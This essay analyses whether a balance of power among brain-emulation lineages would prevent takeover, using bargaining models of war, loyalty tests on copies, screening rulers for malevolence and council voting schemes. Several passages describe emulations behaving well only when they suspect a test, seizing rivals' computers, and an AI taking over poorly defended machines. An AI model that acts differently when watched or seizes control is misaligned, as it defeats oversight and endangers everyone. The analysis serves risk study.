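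A larger N doesn't always mean a safer arrangement. The alliance in the table lowers the effective number, but it leaves the leader facing one opponent with 40 per cent instead of three weaker ones. Populations with the same effective number can also differ in whether one party dominates. Four lineages with 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent have an effective number of 3.3, and so does a population in which one lineage has 55 per cent and 45 others have 1 per cent each. In the second population, the leader is stronger than all the others combined. The largest share therefore matters too. In the original example it is 60 per cent, so 2.4 effective powers may still be too few for a balance, unless defence is easier than attack.

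### What could show how loyal copies would be

Twins and surveys give only weak evidence about how copies would behave, but once emulations work, an operator could test this directly. It could make a thousand copies of one person, let them live apart for a day, a month, a year or ten years of subjective time, and then give each copy a chance to gain at another's expense. This would show how quickly loyalty fades. If most copies still cooperated after ten years, a lineage could spend years training specialists and remain one power. If cooperation collapsed within a month, the lineage would have to restart its members from a saved state every few weeks, erasing whatever they had learned since that state was saved.

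The tests would need high stakes, because a copy who shares $50 with another might not share control of a country. Operators can stage such situations, but Hanson expects emulations in unusual circumstances to suspect that they are in a simulation and so behave especially well. The tests would then overstate how loyal copies are when they are sure nobody is checking. They might still predict fairly well how copies would behave in a real coup, since a copy ordered to storm the parliament would also have good reason to wonder whether the order was a test.

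If the first emulations work for only an afternoon before they need a restart, they will have little time to grow apart, so their lineages may look more united than later ones prove to be. Outsiders would also find test results hard to trust, because the owner of the hardware would run the tests. A company could publish evidence that its copies quarrel if it wanted to look harmless, or that they never quarrel if it wanted to frighten its rivals.

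Until there is evidence of this kind, people who hope for a balance of power should count each lineage as at most one power, and all the lineages under one owner's control as a single power. If a lineage does break into factions, they will have more parties to deal with than they planned for, which has its own dangers. But if they count a million copies as a million checks on one another and the copies turn out to agree, there will be no check at all. Premise 3 is therefore false for a population made from one scan, however large it grows, unless somebody can show that its members would oppose one another. It could hold for emulations of several people if the emulations run on hardware belonging to different owners and have not formed a permanent alliance.

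Someone who wants to rely on a single trusted lineage should assume that its copies will not stay united, because the plan works only if they do. Its supporters therefore need to prove that the copies will be loyal to one another, whereas supporters of a balance of power need to rule that loyalty out.

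## When comparable powers restrain each other

Even if several lineages are independent powers, that alone doesn't stop them from attacking each other. Supporters of a balance of power have to explain why each would hold back, and the usual explanation comes from international relations.

### The theory and its record

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that when one state threatens to dominate the rest, the others build up their strength or join forces against it, so domination should be rare and short-lived. Waltz thought states had done this in every century, but scholars had developed the theory mostly from the history of modern Europe. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, tested it against eight premodern or non-European cases, including Assyria, ancient India, Warring States China and the rise of Rome, and found that in case after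 case one state came to dominate the others.

Kaufman and colleagues collect several possible reasons why states fail to unite against a conqueror. Stopping a conqueror helps every threatened state, including those that do nothing, so each is tempted to leave the fighting to others. Weak states may submit early to get milder terms, while ambitious ones may join the conqueror for a share of the gains. Leaders may also be unsure which state is the main threat, and an alliance against an old empire can help a new one rise. A clever conqueror exploits these problems by buying off its opponents one at a time.

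Europe may have escaped domination by a single state partly because new powers kept arriving. Russia and the United States rose at the edge of the European system and opposed whichever state was winning at its centre. Emulation projects would face new rivals in this way only if the technology leaked. A country that had taken no part in the race could then become a power within months, provided it had the chips.

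Even where a balance survives, it protects the powers in it rather than everyone else. In the eighteenth century, Russia, Prussia and Austria preserved the balance between them by dividing up Poland until none of it was left. In the 2008 debate, Hanson expected self-interest to discourage the rich and powerful from "capricious devastation", as it always had. Shulman answered that rulers usually spare weaker groups because they can trade with them or tax them. Once emulations do all the work more cheaply, most people's labour will be worth less than the food they eat, and their land could hold more computers. Premise 4 therefore holds only if at least one of the powers cares enough about ordinary people to defend them.

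### Seeing, combining and surviving

Rivals can restrain a would-be conqueror only if they see the attempt, combine before it succeeds, and survive the first blow.

A data centre that can run a large workforce of emulations is hard to hide, because it needs buildings, power lines and chips. Outsiders would find it much harder to learn how well its software works. In his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a leader that publishes its methods so that everyone can keep up. The leader would have to trust that no partner was hiding a trick for running emulations ten times as fast as the leader's, which could upset the balance of power without any new buildings.

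This kind of secrecy can cause wars that neither side wants. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that because fighting is destructive and risky, there is nearly always some settlement that both sides would prefer. One reason they miss it is that each side has cause to hide what it knows about its own strength. In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, so they refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria. Japan's chief of staff, who had far better intelligence, put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Fearon points out that Japan could not correct the Russians' mistake, because the Russians had no reason to believe a boast, and the details that might have convinced them would have revealed the plan of attack. A project with a secret trick for speed would also have to choose between revealing its advantage and being underestimated.

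Several rivals can tolerate a longer lead than one rival can, if they combine. If n equal rivals are all L years behind a leader and the doubling time is D, the lead formula makes the leader 2^(L/D) times as capable as each of them. Together they match it as long as

L ≤ D × log₂ n,

where log₂ n is the number of doublings it takes to get from 1 to n. For five rivals, that is about 2.3 doublings. They could match a leader 28 months ahead if capability doubled every year, but only one ten weeks ahead if it doubled every month.

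The coalition might still be fragile. If the leader has a strength of 4 and each of the five rivals has a strength of 1, the rivals win by 5 to 4 when they all fight. If one rival stays out, the sides are equal, and if one joins the leader, the leader wins by 5 to 4. Every member can therefore demand a lot in return for its loyalty, and the leader needs to win over only one of them.

The rivals also have to agree in time. Emulated diplomats could draft a treaty in an afternoon, but if a parliament has to ratify it, the coalition can act no faster than the parliament. According to Kaufman and colleagues, neighbours are usually the first to resist a conqueror, because they are in the most danger and can defend their own ground with few resources, while distant states wait. On a computer network no rival is distant, so none can feel safe enough to wait, but none is protected by distance either.

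Conquerors have also had to govern people who were loyal to their own country and often rebelled. A lineage that could staff an occupation with copies of tested officials would find this easier, which would weaken a traditional limit on empires.

Emulations have a clear advantage over countries in surviving a first strike, because a lineage can store copies of its files on several continents. But a stored file can't fight until somebody runs it. To deter an attacker, a lineage would need working computers that the attack can't reach, weapons or allies, and somebody with the authority to give orders after the main data centre is destroyed.

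### Koene's balance of intelligence

The neuroscientist Randal Koene, who advocates emulation, thought that people already keep a "balance of intelligence" among themselves. His 2011 abstract, *Embracing competitive developments*, started from the idea that competition and natural selection go on everywhere and at every scale, and in 2012 he applied that idea to safety. He considered it unrealistic to expect the worldwide cooperation needed to build a superintelligent AI with permanently friendly goals, and he thought a mind that learns could not have goals that never change. But he thought that if people could move their minds to faster and more adaptable hardware, they might keep up with AI and restore the balance at a higher level.

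Koene was right that no human being is clever or strong enough to overpower everybody else. A few ordinary people can usually restrain an exceptional one because each person has one body, needs sleep and thinks at about the same speed as the others, but emulation removes all of these limits. People also rely on police and courts to protect them from their neighbours, and a national government with a monopoly on force is closer to a small singleton than to a balance of power.

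Koene suspected that human intelligence might be so finely tuned that most changes would endanger survival, yet he valued emulation because it would let people experiment with changing their abilities and even what they find rewarding. This adds another difficulty, because the more these experiments succeeded, the less the resulting minds would resemble the human minds that now keep each other in check.

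In a March 2012 response to Koene, the cognitive scientist Philip Rubin complained about hubris and a neglect of complexity in proposals of this sort, but did not discuss whether a balance of power would hold. His example was a chair, which a person uses as a seat, a mouse uses as shelter from the rain and an elephant might crush. To copy a chair, a builder needs to know what it is for and who uses it. Rubin thought that people who want to build brains concentrate on neurons or consciousness and pay too little attention to meaning, culture, the body and its surroundings.

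His criticism also applies to the balance of power. If people restrain themselves partly because of the bodies, habits and institutions they live with, a brain scan alone would not preserve that restraint. An adult's emulation would remember a human upbringing, so it would not lose its restraint at once. But after a century of subjective time in a data centre, surrounded by copies of itself, it might have little restraint left.

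### Deterrence when the dead can come back

Restraint between nuclear powers depends heavily on the fear of retaliation. Shulman asks what would happen if one side did not fear death. He imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction, where whichever attacks first would completely destroy the other, but retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attackers. Attackers who want to live would have an excellent reason to stay at peace, since each would face a 90 per cent chance of death. For a superorganism of emulations, the loss would be little worse than the copying and deletion its members accept every day, because it could run the lost members again once it had used the spoils of war to build new hardware.

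How soon a weakened power could recover depends on the pace of growth. A power reduced to a tenth of its size needs about 3.3 doublings to regain it. At the present pace of the world economy, recovery would take 50 years. If the economy doubled every three weeks, it would take ten weeks.

Shulman's example is less worrying if there are three powers. Suppose A, B and C start out equal, and A destroys B but loses 90 per cent of its own strength to the retaliation. C is now ten times as strong as A and can take B's land and minerals. Even a superorganism that did not care about its dead members would care about losing what they died to gain. The attacker therefore has the strongest incentive to strike when it has only one serious rival, or when it can destroy all its rivals at once.

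In another respect, the problem may be wider than Shulman suggests. An ordinary, selfish emulation with a backup in another country might expect to lose a day of memories and wait ten weeks for new hardware if it were destroyed. Whether this would deter it depends on whether it thinks the restored backup would be itself. Biological people have no backups, so deterrence should work on a government of emulations only to the extent that the government answers to biological people or cares about them.

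### Attacking before it is too late

Two powers that are comparable today may know that they won't be next year, and this can lead to war even if both want peace and neither has any secrets. Fearon called this a commitment problem. The rising power would like to promise that it won't take advantage of its future strength, but nobody can make it keep the promise once it is strong. In 1914, fear of Russia's growing army made some German leaders more willing to risk a war, though Fearon does not claim that this fear was enough to start one. He thinks a Russian promise of restraint in the Balkans would have been so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth making.

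In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) worked out how large the expected change must be. Suppose two evenly matched powers share an income of 100 a year. A war would destroy 20 per cent of it, and the winner would take the rest. If they fight, each has a 50 per cent chance of getting 80, which is worth 40 on average. Both would therefore prefer to divide the income equally and get 50 each.

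Now suppose one power's chance of winning is about to rise. If the chance rises to 60 per cent, that power could expect 48 from a war, so it will demand at least 48 in peacetime. This leaves its rival with up to 52, which is more than the 40 it could expect from fighting now. But if the chance rises to 80 per cent, the rising power can demand 64. Its rival would then get 36 at most, so it would do better to attack at once.

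In general, let p be the rising power's present chance of winning, Δ the coming increase in that chance and d the fraction of the income that war destroys. The declining power expects (1 − p)(1 − d) if it fights now. If it waits, it will get at most 1 − (p + Δ)(1 − d). If both powers are patient enough to ignore the short time before the change, the declining power does better by attacking when

(1 − p)(1 − d) > 1 − (p + Δ)(1 − d),

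which simplifies to

Δ > d / (1 − d).

The present odds, p, drop out. Only the size of the change and the destructiveness of war matter.

| Share of the income that war destroys | Increase in the rival's chance of winning that makes attack worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 2% | more than 2 percentage points |
| 10% | more than 11 points |
| 20% | more than 25 points |
| 33% | more than 50 points |
| 50% or above | no increase is large enough |

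More destructive wars are therefore easier to prevent. This makes Shulman's superorganisms dangerous in a second way, because a power that cares little about its own casualties sees war as less destructive.

A gradual transition reduces the incentive for war because it shifts the balance of power less. Suppose two powers are equal until one starts using emulations a year before the other, and each power's chance of winning a war equals its share of their combined capability. If capability doubles every 15 years, the leader's chance rises from 50 to about 51 per cent, which is hardly enough to justify a war. If it doubles every year, the leader's chance rises to 67 per cent, and its rival should attack if war would destroy 10 per cent of the income but not if it would destroy 20 per cent. If it doubles every month, the leader's chance rises to nearly 100 per cent, and the rival should attack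 in both cases.

For a war that destroys 20 per cent, the critical lead is about 1.6 doublings, which is 24 years, 19 months or seven weeks, depending on which of the three doubling times applies. In a real war the critical lead may be smaller, because a modest lead in total capability can come with an overwhelming lead in weapons. The attacker here is the follower, who may bomb a leading project that has done nothing wrong and intends no harm, simply because nobody can be sure of stopping it later.

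Slow change also gives the rising power time to pay for peace. Suppose again that its chance of winning rises from 50 to 80 per cent, and that each side values next year's income 5 per cent less than this year's. If the chance rises steadily over two years, the rising power can give its rival all the income for those years. With the 36 a year the rival gets afterwards, the deal is worth about 42 a year to it, more than the 40 it expects from fighting. The rising power also gains by paying. But if the chance stays at 50 per cent for two years and then jumps to 80 overnight, the rival can take the money and attack the day before the jump. A hardware overhang would make such jumps more likely.

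The leader could also give away some of its new strength. Fearon notes that European states that gained territory were expected to allow others compensating gains, which gave the others less reason to attack them. Emulation software would be easier to hand over than a province, since copying it costs almost nothing. However, Powell shows that bargaining over sources of power can fail when a single concession abruptly changes the odds, as giving up a mountain pass might. A leader can hand over chips in batches and stop if its rival breaks the agreement, but it has to hand over a working emulation whole and can't take back a file that its rival has copied.

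### What speed-up changes

A power may also attack because it expects to do much better by striking first. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Past cooperation doesn't help, because the victim of a surprise attack may not survive to punish it. Powell finds that the same threshold applies, since a power that decides not to strike gives its rival the opportunity. If war destroys 20 per cent of the income, no peace is stable once striking first, rather than being struck first, raises a power's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points, for instance from less than 38 per cent to more than 63 per cent.

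Fearon doubts that the advantage of attacking first has often been enough to cause a war by itself. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in attacking first, but they had been at peace for years with the same weapons. More often, such an advantage leaves fewer settlements that both sides will accept, which makes other disputes harder to resolve.

Speed-up could make a missile attack less tempting. If a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, human commanders have that long to decide whether the warning is real. Emulated commanders would experience those 30 minutes as two and a half hours at the fivefold speed-up that current chips allow, and as more than five days at 260 times human speed. They could check the warning, call the other side and avoid a hasty mistake. An attack on computers is different because the attackers can speed up too, and humans might learn about the war only after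 it had ended.

How the speed of emulations affects preventive war depends on what else speeds up. If emulations run 260 times as fast as people but still wait for ordinary factories, a shift in the balance of power that takes one year gives them 260 subjective years to bargain over it. Each round of negotiations would then deal with only a tiny change. But if factories and research also speed up 260-fold, the powers have no more time to negotiate over a shift of the same size than they had before, and any government that still runs at human speed has much less.

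The most dangerous case may be when only one side is about to speed up. A change that takes a month will look sudden to the slower rival, which has a reason to attack before it happens. Yudkowsky described an extreme version in which a state has a one-day lead and nanotechnology is already available. Its emulations might reach 100,000 times human speed within an hour and a million times within the next. Ordinary diplomacy could still keep up with emulations at five times human speed, but at 100,000 times, an hour contains more than 11 years of thinking, so the other states would have no time to offer or demand anything.

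### If computers can be stolen

A successful computer intrusion could capture a rival's machines undamaged, whereas bombing destroys much of what the winner hoped to gain. The attacker could fill the captured machines with copies of its own best people, who could then break into more. In Powell's terms, d would fall to almost nothing, so even a small expected decline in power would be a reason to attack. The advantage of striking first could also be enormous. A lineage that began with 10 per cent of the world's computing power and doubled its share with each round of thefts would have 80 per cent after three rounds.

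Eckersley and Sandberg think the danger of emulation depends on the contest between attackers and defenders in computer security. They consider emulation comparatively safe if owners can enforce their property rights in computing power, but expect it to destabilise relations between countries if thieves can easily take that power. Yudkowsky raised a similar possibility in 2008 with the example of an AI that takes over all the poorly defended computers on the Internet and then defends them against other AIs.

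Thefts like that would be difficult for the first emulations. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that each one needs at least 10,000 chips, which have to work together in steps of a tenth of a millisecond. Messages between cities take several milliseconds, so an emulation spread over thousands of stolen office computers would run at a small fraction of human speed. The thief would have to capture whole data centres, which have few owners and can have professional guards. But if engineers made emulations a thousand times more efficient, a few dozen chips would be enough, and thousands of ordinary companies would have machines worth stealing.

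Whether openness makes a balance of power safer also depends on computer security. If computers are secure, Eckersley and Sandberg think open emulation technology would reduce the danger. Publishing the methods would also shorten any one group's lead. If computers are deeply and unavoidably insecure, they think openness may be more dangerous, because anyone who could take over a data centre would also have emulations to run in it. They see some reason to think that defence can win, so they tentatively recommend open science and free software.

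A project that keeps its code secret can still publish it a year later, after experts have tried and failed to break into the machines. But it can't take the code back if it publishes first and the machines then prove easy to steal. This favours testing the defences before publishing, although the delay also lengthens the leader's lead.

### Does expecting a war produce one?

Hanson thought much of this reasoning was itself dangerous. In "Total Tech Wars", a post in the 2008 debate, he pointed out that people can describe any new technology as a race and any race as a total war. Each side then concludes that it must never cooperate with the other, tolerate dissent at home or spend anything on luxuries. In his view, a total war exists whenever any substantial group believes it does, because everyone else must then act accordingly. He added that governments tend to overestimate the benefits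 of being first and have wasted a great deal of money on races they thought they had to win.

He preferred emulation firms that seek profits and come to depend on one another because each expects the others to do the same. Most conflicts already happen within a system of peace and property, where winners seldom use their gains to hurt the losers. He parodied Shulman's position as a speech about an enemy bent on annihilation, and told Shulman to imagine instead how people would choose if they thought war was unlikely.

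Shulman expected states to be less peaceful when they had no material interest in peace, and to disarm their rivals when they could do so safely, though he denied that he was calling peace impossible. He therefore thought that an unstable race for a winner-take-all technology needed either treaties backed by inspection or trust in the leader's motives. James Miller added that war is rare today mostly because it doesn't benefit the attacker. He said that more than a third of men among the Yanomamö of Brazil die in warfare. Hanson agreed that war can benefit the attacker, but he wanted a specific reason to think that it would in the case of emulations.

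Yudkowsky separated the two positions by distinguishing three cases. In the first, technology advances so smoothly that nobody can take over even if everyone keeps secrets. In the second, one party pulls ahead if the parties keep secrets but not if they share. In the third, a single discovery lets somebody take over however much the parties have shared. He argued that a prediction of war can be self-fulfilling only in the second case. He thought AI belonged in the third case and nanotechnology probably in the second. In his exchange with Hanson on this point, he did not say where he would put emulation.

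Powell's threshold leads to a similar division. If the coming change is well below the threshold, fear is the main danger. A government that wrongly believes its rival is ten doublings ahead may start an unjustified war, and Hanson's advice would help prevent it. If the change is above the threshold, calm language is not enough. In Fearon's model of preventive war, both sides understand each other perfectly and neither is bent on conquest, yet one still attacks. Preventing that attack requires making the change smaller or slower, or making war more harmful to the attacker.

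Hanson accepted some of this. He wrote that a late breakthrough in modelling could make one group enormously rich, and that the group might try to turn its breakthrough into overwhelming military power if it believed it was in a total war. He still wanted an argument that this would happen, whereas Shulman wanted safeguards in case it did.

A treaty could reduce the danger by limiting how fast the leader pulls ahead and by letting its rivals check that it complies. Trusting the leader without such a treaty is much harder for them, because they have to give up their chance to attack while they are still strong. If they have misjudged the leader's motives, they may find out only when they can no longer resist.

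## Trusting one emulation or many

Everyone has to decide whether to trust a leader, not only its rivals, because everyone will live under it if it wins. People who plan to rely on a single emulation usually try to justify that trust in advance, by choosing one person very carefully and testing copies before any of them has power.

### The case for one emulation

People have thousands of years of experience with human motives but none with those of a newly designed mind. Salamon therefore calls emulations a "relatively known quantity", and she argues that people could build more of the safety infrastructure for them before the technology exists. Some supporters add that an emulation accurate enough to do skilled work will probably have kept most of its original's motives too, whereas a careless AI developer might build a system that is very capable but indifferent to people. That seems right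 for large errors, which would leave an emulation unable to work at all. Small errors are more worrying, because some patients with damage to the front of the brain keep their intelligence but lose much of their judgement and their concern for others.

A leader without rivals could also be more careful. Projects in a race are tempted to skip safety work, whereas an unchallenged leader could use its whole lead for it, which in Salamon's example means thousands of subjective years. She suggests that emulations might take fewer risks than other people because they could live indefinitely, and that having lived through one radical change in technology, they might take the next one more seriously. They might also be better at supervising dangerous research. As computers get faster, human researchers have less time to think about each calculation their machines perform, but emulations would speed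 up along with the computers and could keep track of what the machines were doing.

Althaus and Baumann, in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, name Marcus Aurelius, Lee Kuan Yew and Mikhail Gorbachev among leaders who rose within fairly autocratic systems and still introduced relatively beneficial policies. Such a leader's achievements depend heavily on the successor, and an emulation that never died wouldn't need one. But death has been the main limit on the worst rulers. Stalin and Mao both held power until they died, and an emulated Stalin could have gone on ruling.

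### What tests could show

Shulman proposed repeatedly testing copies of emulations to choose members of a police force. A project could choose its ruler the same way, though Salamon thinks moral objections might prevent this.

Althaus and Baumann consider it crucial to screen for malevolence among the first people whose brains are scanned. By malevolence they mean highly elevated levels of some or all of Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. Most existing measures are interviews or questionnaires, which a clever liar can pass. Former colleagues can describe how a candidate really behaves, unless the candidate has charmed them too. Psychologists also know least about malevolent people with good self-control, because they mainly study psychopaths who have gone to prison or needed treatment, and people with good self-control usually avoid both. *What is malevolence?* adds that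 people with these traits can have moral convictions, so a candidate's sincere principles don't rule the traits out.

Brain measurements might be harder to fake. Researchers could look for signs of pleasure, or a lack of distress, when somebody watches another person in pain. Emulation would make these measurements easy, because software can record every simulated neuron. But researchers would still need examples to learn what a dangerous brain looks like, and most of those would still come from people who got caught.

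Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 candidates would abuse absolute power, and that 20 of those 100 lie well enough to pass any test. Each test catches 90 per cent of the other dangerous candidates and never rejects a good one. After one test, 928 candidates remain, and 28 of them (3 per cent) are dangerous. A second test reduces that share to 2.3 per cent, but a hundred more reduce it only to about 2.2 per cent, because the 20 liars pass every time. Testing has made a random choice from the pool more than four times as safe, but more of the same testing won't reduce the remaining risk.

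Even an honest candidate may have a weakness that shows up only rarely. If a thousand copies of someone all refuse to join a staged coup, the true failure rate could still, by standard statistics, be up to about 3 in 1,000. At that rate, a ruler who faced a thousand similar temptations would have a 95 per cent chance of giving in at least once. The calculation also assumes that the staged temptations resemble the real ones, and no operator can safely test that by giving a copy real control of the world.

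An operator could edit the emulation as well as test it. A commenter on the essay *3. Uploading* thought experiments with full access to an emulated brain could produce something much more trustworthy than an unfamiliar AI, but admitted that this would be dystopian. Everyone would also then have to trust whoever did the editing.

### Does power itself corrupt?

If power changes people, tests on powerless copies won't show the change. *3. Uploading* argues that almost no autocrats in history have served their citizens well, and that even a very moral person given superhuman abilities might start dictating how everyone should live. But the essay concedes that autocrats may be a biased sample. Most fought for the position, so their record doesn't show whether power made them worse or worse people sought it.

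In *Cheating at the Top*, Kim and Guinote (2021) tried to separate the two explanations in five studies with 1,366 people. In the first, 204 students threw a die twice where nobody could see and reported the total, which decided how many raffle tickets they received. Students who rated themselves as more dominant, meaning forceful and used to getting their own way, reported higher totals. In the second study, 179 employees threw a virtual die that the researchers had fixed to give a total of 12. Employees needed to report at least 14 to qualify for a well-paid extra task, and 35 per cent lied.

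Kim and Guinote found that people in senior jobs were more likely to lie, but also more dominant. Once the researchers accounted for dominance, the link between seniority and lying was no longer statistically significant. In two further studies, giving people power at random had inconsistent effects. The researchers suggest that dishonesty among powerful people may come mostly from the kind of person who gains power.

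Their evidence against a corrupting effect is weaker than their evidence about dominance. In the study of employees, allowing for dominance reduced the estimated effect of a senior job by only about a sixth. The study was also small, so power could easily have an effect too.

Other experiments are also inconclusive. *When those who know do share* found no reliable sign that people with power keep useful information from others, though its first experiment, which was small, gave some support for the idea. In the experiment in *Power motivation arousal promotes prosocial behavior in the dictator game*, people watched film scenes about power and then divided money between themselves and a stranger in need. The scenes could make people more generous, but this depended on whether the experimenter was watching. This makes it harder to judge a future ruler by its behaviour under observation. Some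 of the techniques in this field may not work at all. One team had reported that people led to feel powerful became much better at golf and darts, but *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)* found that power may have little or no effect on such skills.

The bigger limitation is that laboratory power lasts perhaps an hour, usually covers one partner or a small sum of money, and is subject to an experimenter who can stop the session. A ruler without rivals has no such check. These studies are therefore weak evidence about whether absolute power corrupts, but they do give a reason to worry about who applies for it. Althaus and Baumann observe that a lottery or a hereditary monarchy gives power to people who are just as likely to be malevolent as the general population, and that this may be better than a fierce competition that favours the ruthless. A project seeking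 someone to rule the world would probably be safer choosing a person at random than inviting applications.

### Upload sufficiency

The proposer in the September 2025 debate about uploading named two claims about how far an emulation would share its original's aims. "Weak upload sufficiency" is the claim that a typical emulation cares at least a little about the person it came from. "Strong upload sufficiency" is the claim that the two can have almost exactly the same aims, and that the emulation can even act purely to carry out what its original wanted before the scan. The proposer was confident of the weak claim and thought the strong one was roughly true of some people but not of others.

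If the weak claim is true, an emulation that came to rule the world would protect its original and try to give her a good life. The proposer allowed for exceptions, since an operator could probably torture an emulation into turning on its original, or drive it insane by running it 10,000 times as fast as everything around it.

Both claims cover only the original. An emulated tyrant who loved his original like a brother would satisfy both, and everyone else would still live under a tyrant. *3. Uploading* makes the general point that uploads would not be aligned with other people because people are not aligned with one another. Anyone who wants to trust a single emulation therefore also has to show that its original is good to strangers.

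Several people in the debate pressed this point. One feared that someone, somewhere, would lovingly build a Hell and send people to it, and that a faithful emulation of that person would be as dangerous as any rogue AI. The proposer was relying on a larger group of emulations to restrain such people, but someone who wants only one emulation can't give that answer.

A supporter of a single ruler might reply that cruelty comes partly from fear, ignorance and unmet needs, which a secure emulation could leave behind. *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad* defends a version of this view. CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is roughly what somebody would want after becoming wiser and thinking for much longer. The post argues that a dictator's or a scammer's values, extended in this way, would be no worse than those of a random non-human mammal or a current AI model, which is a low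 standard for a world ruler. The argument also helps only if the ruler reflects before it acts, and *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* warns that malevolence and ideological fanaticism might survive that reflection.

The AI safety writer Wei Dai, who also took part, feared what people might do with the resources of whole stars or galaxies. Dai agreed that choosing the first emulations for their skill at philosophy would ease this fear, but expected it to be politically difficult because many people would object to rulers whose views were so unlike their own. Good philosophers are unusually likely to be atheists, for example. Dai preferred to pause AI development for decades, and found uploading carefully selected people somewhat acceptable but much scarier, partly because power corrupts.

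### A long reign

Another commenter was sure that their values had changed over the previous ten years and expected a fast copy of themselves to diverge quickly. The proposer replied that people usually approve of how their values have changed, and that adults are much more stable than children. This approval didn't reassure the commenter, since people judge their old values by their new ones. A ruler who had slowly become indifferent to humans would probably approve of the change too.

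The proposer conceded that an emulation would have to keep studying its original just to remember exactly what she wanted, and suspected that strong sufficiency would usually decay into weak sufficiency, or sometimes into something worse. No one has data on this, because no human mind has lived for more than about 120 years.

Even a slow change in an emulation becomes an urgent problem if the emulation runs fast. Suppose an emulation has a 1 per cent chance of becoming dangerous in each subjective decade. If it runs at five times human speed, it lives through ten subjective decades in 20 calendar years, and its chance of becoming dangerous is about 10 per cent. At 260 times human speed, it lives through 520 subjective decades in the same period, and the chance is over 99 per cent. A careful project would therefore run its ruler slowly, giving up some of the thinking time that made the lead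 attractive.

The ruler could also agree to restart from a saved state every ten years, but it could refuse once it had turned bad. If somebody else could force it to restart, it would not be the real ruler. A single ruler's first serious failure is therefore likely to be permanent.

### One ruler, nine voters or nine powers

Suppose, for illustration, that each candidate has a 10 per cent chance of being bad, meaning that they would cause a disaster if they could. Nobody knows the real figure. If a single candidate rules, the chance of disaster is 10 per cent.

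Now suppose nine candidates rule together and can do nothing important without a majority. At least five of them have to be bad before they can cause a disaster. If each one's character is independent of the others', the chance is

C(9,5) × 0.1⁵ × 0.9⁴ + C(9,6) × 0.1⁶ × 0.9³ + … + 0.1⁹ ≈ 0.0009,

where C(9,k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of nine. That is about 0.09 per cent, or less than a hundredth of the risk from one ruler.

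But if any one of the nine can cause a disaster alone, the world is safe only if all nine are good. The chance of disaster is then 1 − 0.9⁹, or 61 per cent, about six times the risk from one ruler.

Both results change if the nine might share a flaw. Suppose half of each candidate's 10 per cent chance of being bad comes from something that would make all nine bad, such as a mistake in the emulation software. There is then a 5 per cent chance that all nine are bad, which voting cannot reduce.

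| Arrangement | Chance of disaster if errors are independent | Chance if half the risk is shared |
|---|---|---|
| One ruler | 10% | 10% |
| Nine who need a majority | 0.09% | 5% |
| Nine who can each act alone | 61% | 42% |

Adding voters doesn't reduce the shared part of the risk, so a council of 99 would still have a 5 per cent chance of disaster. If the nine are copies of one person and still agree about everything, all of the risk is shared and the chance of disaster is 10 per cent under any voting rule. When each mind can act alone, a shared flaw is less dangerous than separate flaws would be, because the minds are more likely to be bad at the same time, which leaves more cases in which all nine are good.

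The majority's advantage also depends on who gets the seats and whether members can be bribed or persuaded. If competition for places raised each member's chance of being bad from 10 to 30 per cent, at least five of the nine would be bad 9.9 per cent of the time, making the council hardly safer than one ruler picked from the original pool. If each member's chance stayed at 10 per cent but three bad members could always get two others to vote with them, the risk would be 5.3 per cent rather than 0.09 per cent.

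A majority vote among nine emulations can stop one of them from doing harm only if that emulation needs the others' agreement to act. One member can't order an army to attack, for example, if the officers obey only a majority. But if each emulation can design a deadly virus by itself, or torture copies on a private server that nobody monitors, a vote won't stop the worst of the nine from doing so.

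A balance of power between nine lineages, each with its own data centres and weapons, starts out closer to the 61 per cent case than to the council. Its members can act without one another's permission, so its safety depends on whether the rest can stop a bad one in time. If the others fail to stop each bad power with probability f, and the failures are independent, the chance of disaster is 1 − (1 − 0.1f)⁹. This equals the 10 per cent risk from a single ruler when f is about 0.12. The other powers would have to contain a bad one 88 per cent of the time to match one ruler chosen from the same pool, before counting any wars that the good powers start among themselves out of fear. *3. Uploading* doubts that they could if the bad one had made itself much more intelligent than the rest. It proposes a legal system run by an AI at least twice as clever as the cleverest upload, which would require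 everyone to trust that AI.

Voting has one large advantage over a long reign by a single ruler, because a group can correct its members while most of them are still good. A single ruler has no equal who could do this. Suppose again that each mind has a 1 per cent chance of going bad in a subjective decade, but that nine of them rule by majority and all restart from saved states once every subjective decade. A member that goes bad can't refuse to restart, because the other eight will insist. The group loses control of the process only if five go bad in the same decade, which has a chance of about one in 80 million. Over 520 subjective decades, the total risk is about six in a million, compared with over 99 per cent for the single ruler. The group's figure is unrealistically low because it ignores shared flaws, but the reason for the difference is sound.

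### What would make errors independent

Premise 5, that several powers are safer than one trusted mind, therefore holds only where a disaster would require several minds to agree, and those minds don't tend to go wrong together. People could, to some extent, make the minds less likely to go wrong together.

They would have to start by scanning different people, and it matters who chooses them. If one committee picks all nine, the nine will tend to share the committee's blind spots. The proposer in the 2025 debate hoped, if uploaded early, to add many "rationalists" (members of the online community where the debate took place) to the second batch. They might be thoughtful, but they have read many of the same books and persuaded one another of many of the same opinions. Nine candidates from nine countries, each chosen by a different method and at least some by lottery, would have less in common.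 Choosing them this way would also partly address Dai's worry about unrepresentative rulers.

The technology is harder to diversify. If all nine run on the same emulation software, a software shortcut that slightly weakens sympathy or impulse control would affect all of them. Schons expects the first human model to combine data from many brains. If it does, every emulation built from it would inherit its errors. Independent projects could build separate emulation programs, but this would be expensive, and the second might come years after the first. The nine would also need computers with different owners, so that one intruder couldn't alter them all.

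Even emulations of nine different people may come to share the same mistaken view of the outside world if they spend a thousand subjective years in the same data centre, reading the same reports and talking mostly to one another. They could reduce this risk by living apart, working with ordinary people and writing down their opinions before discussing them.

The case for a council also depends on whether power corrupts people in general. If the danger lies mostly in dominant or malevolent individuals, as Kim and Guinote's results suggest, the members' failures are fairly independent, and choosing nine people separately helps a great deal. If absolute power corrupts nearly everyone, no selection process will remove the flaw. A council might still do better than a single ruler, but only because each member holds a ninth of the power and answers to the other eight.

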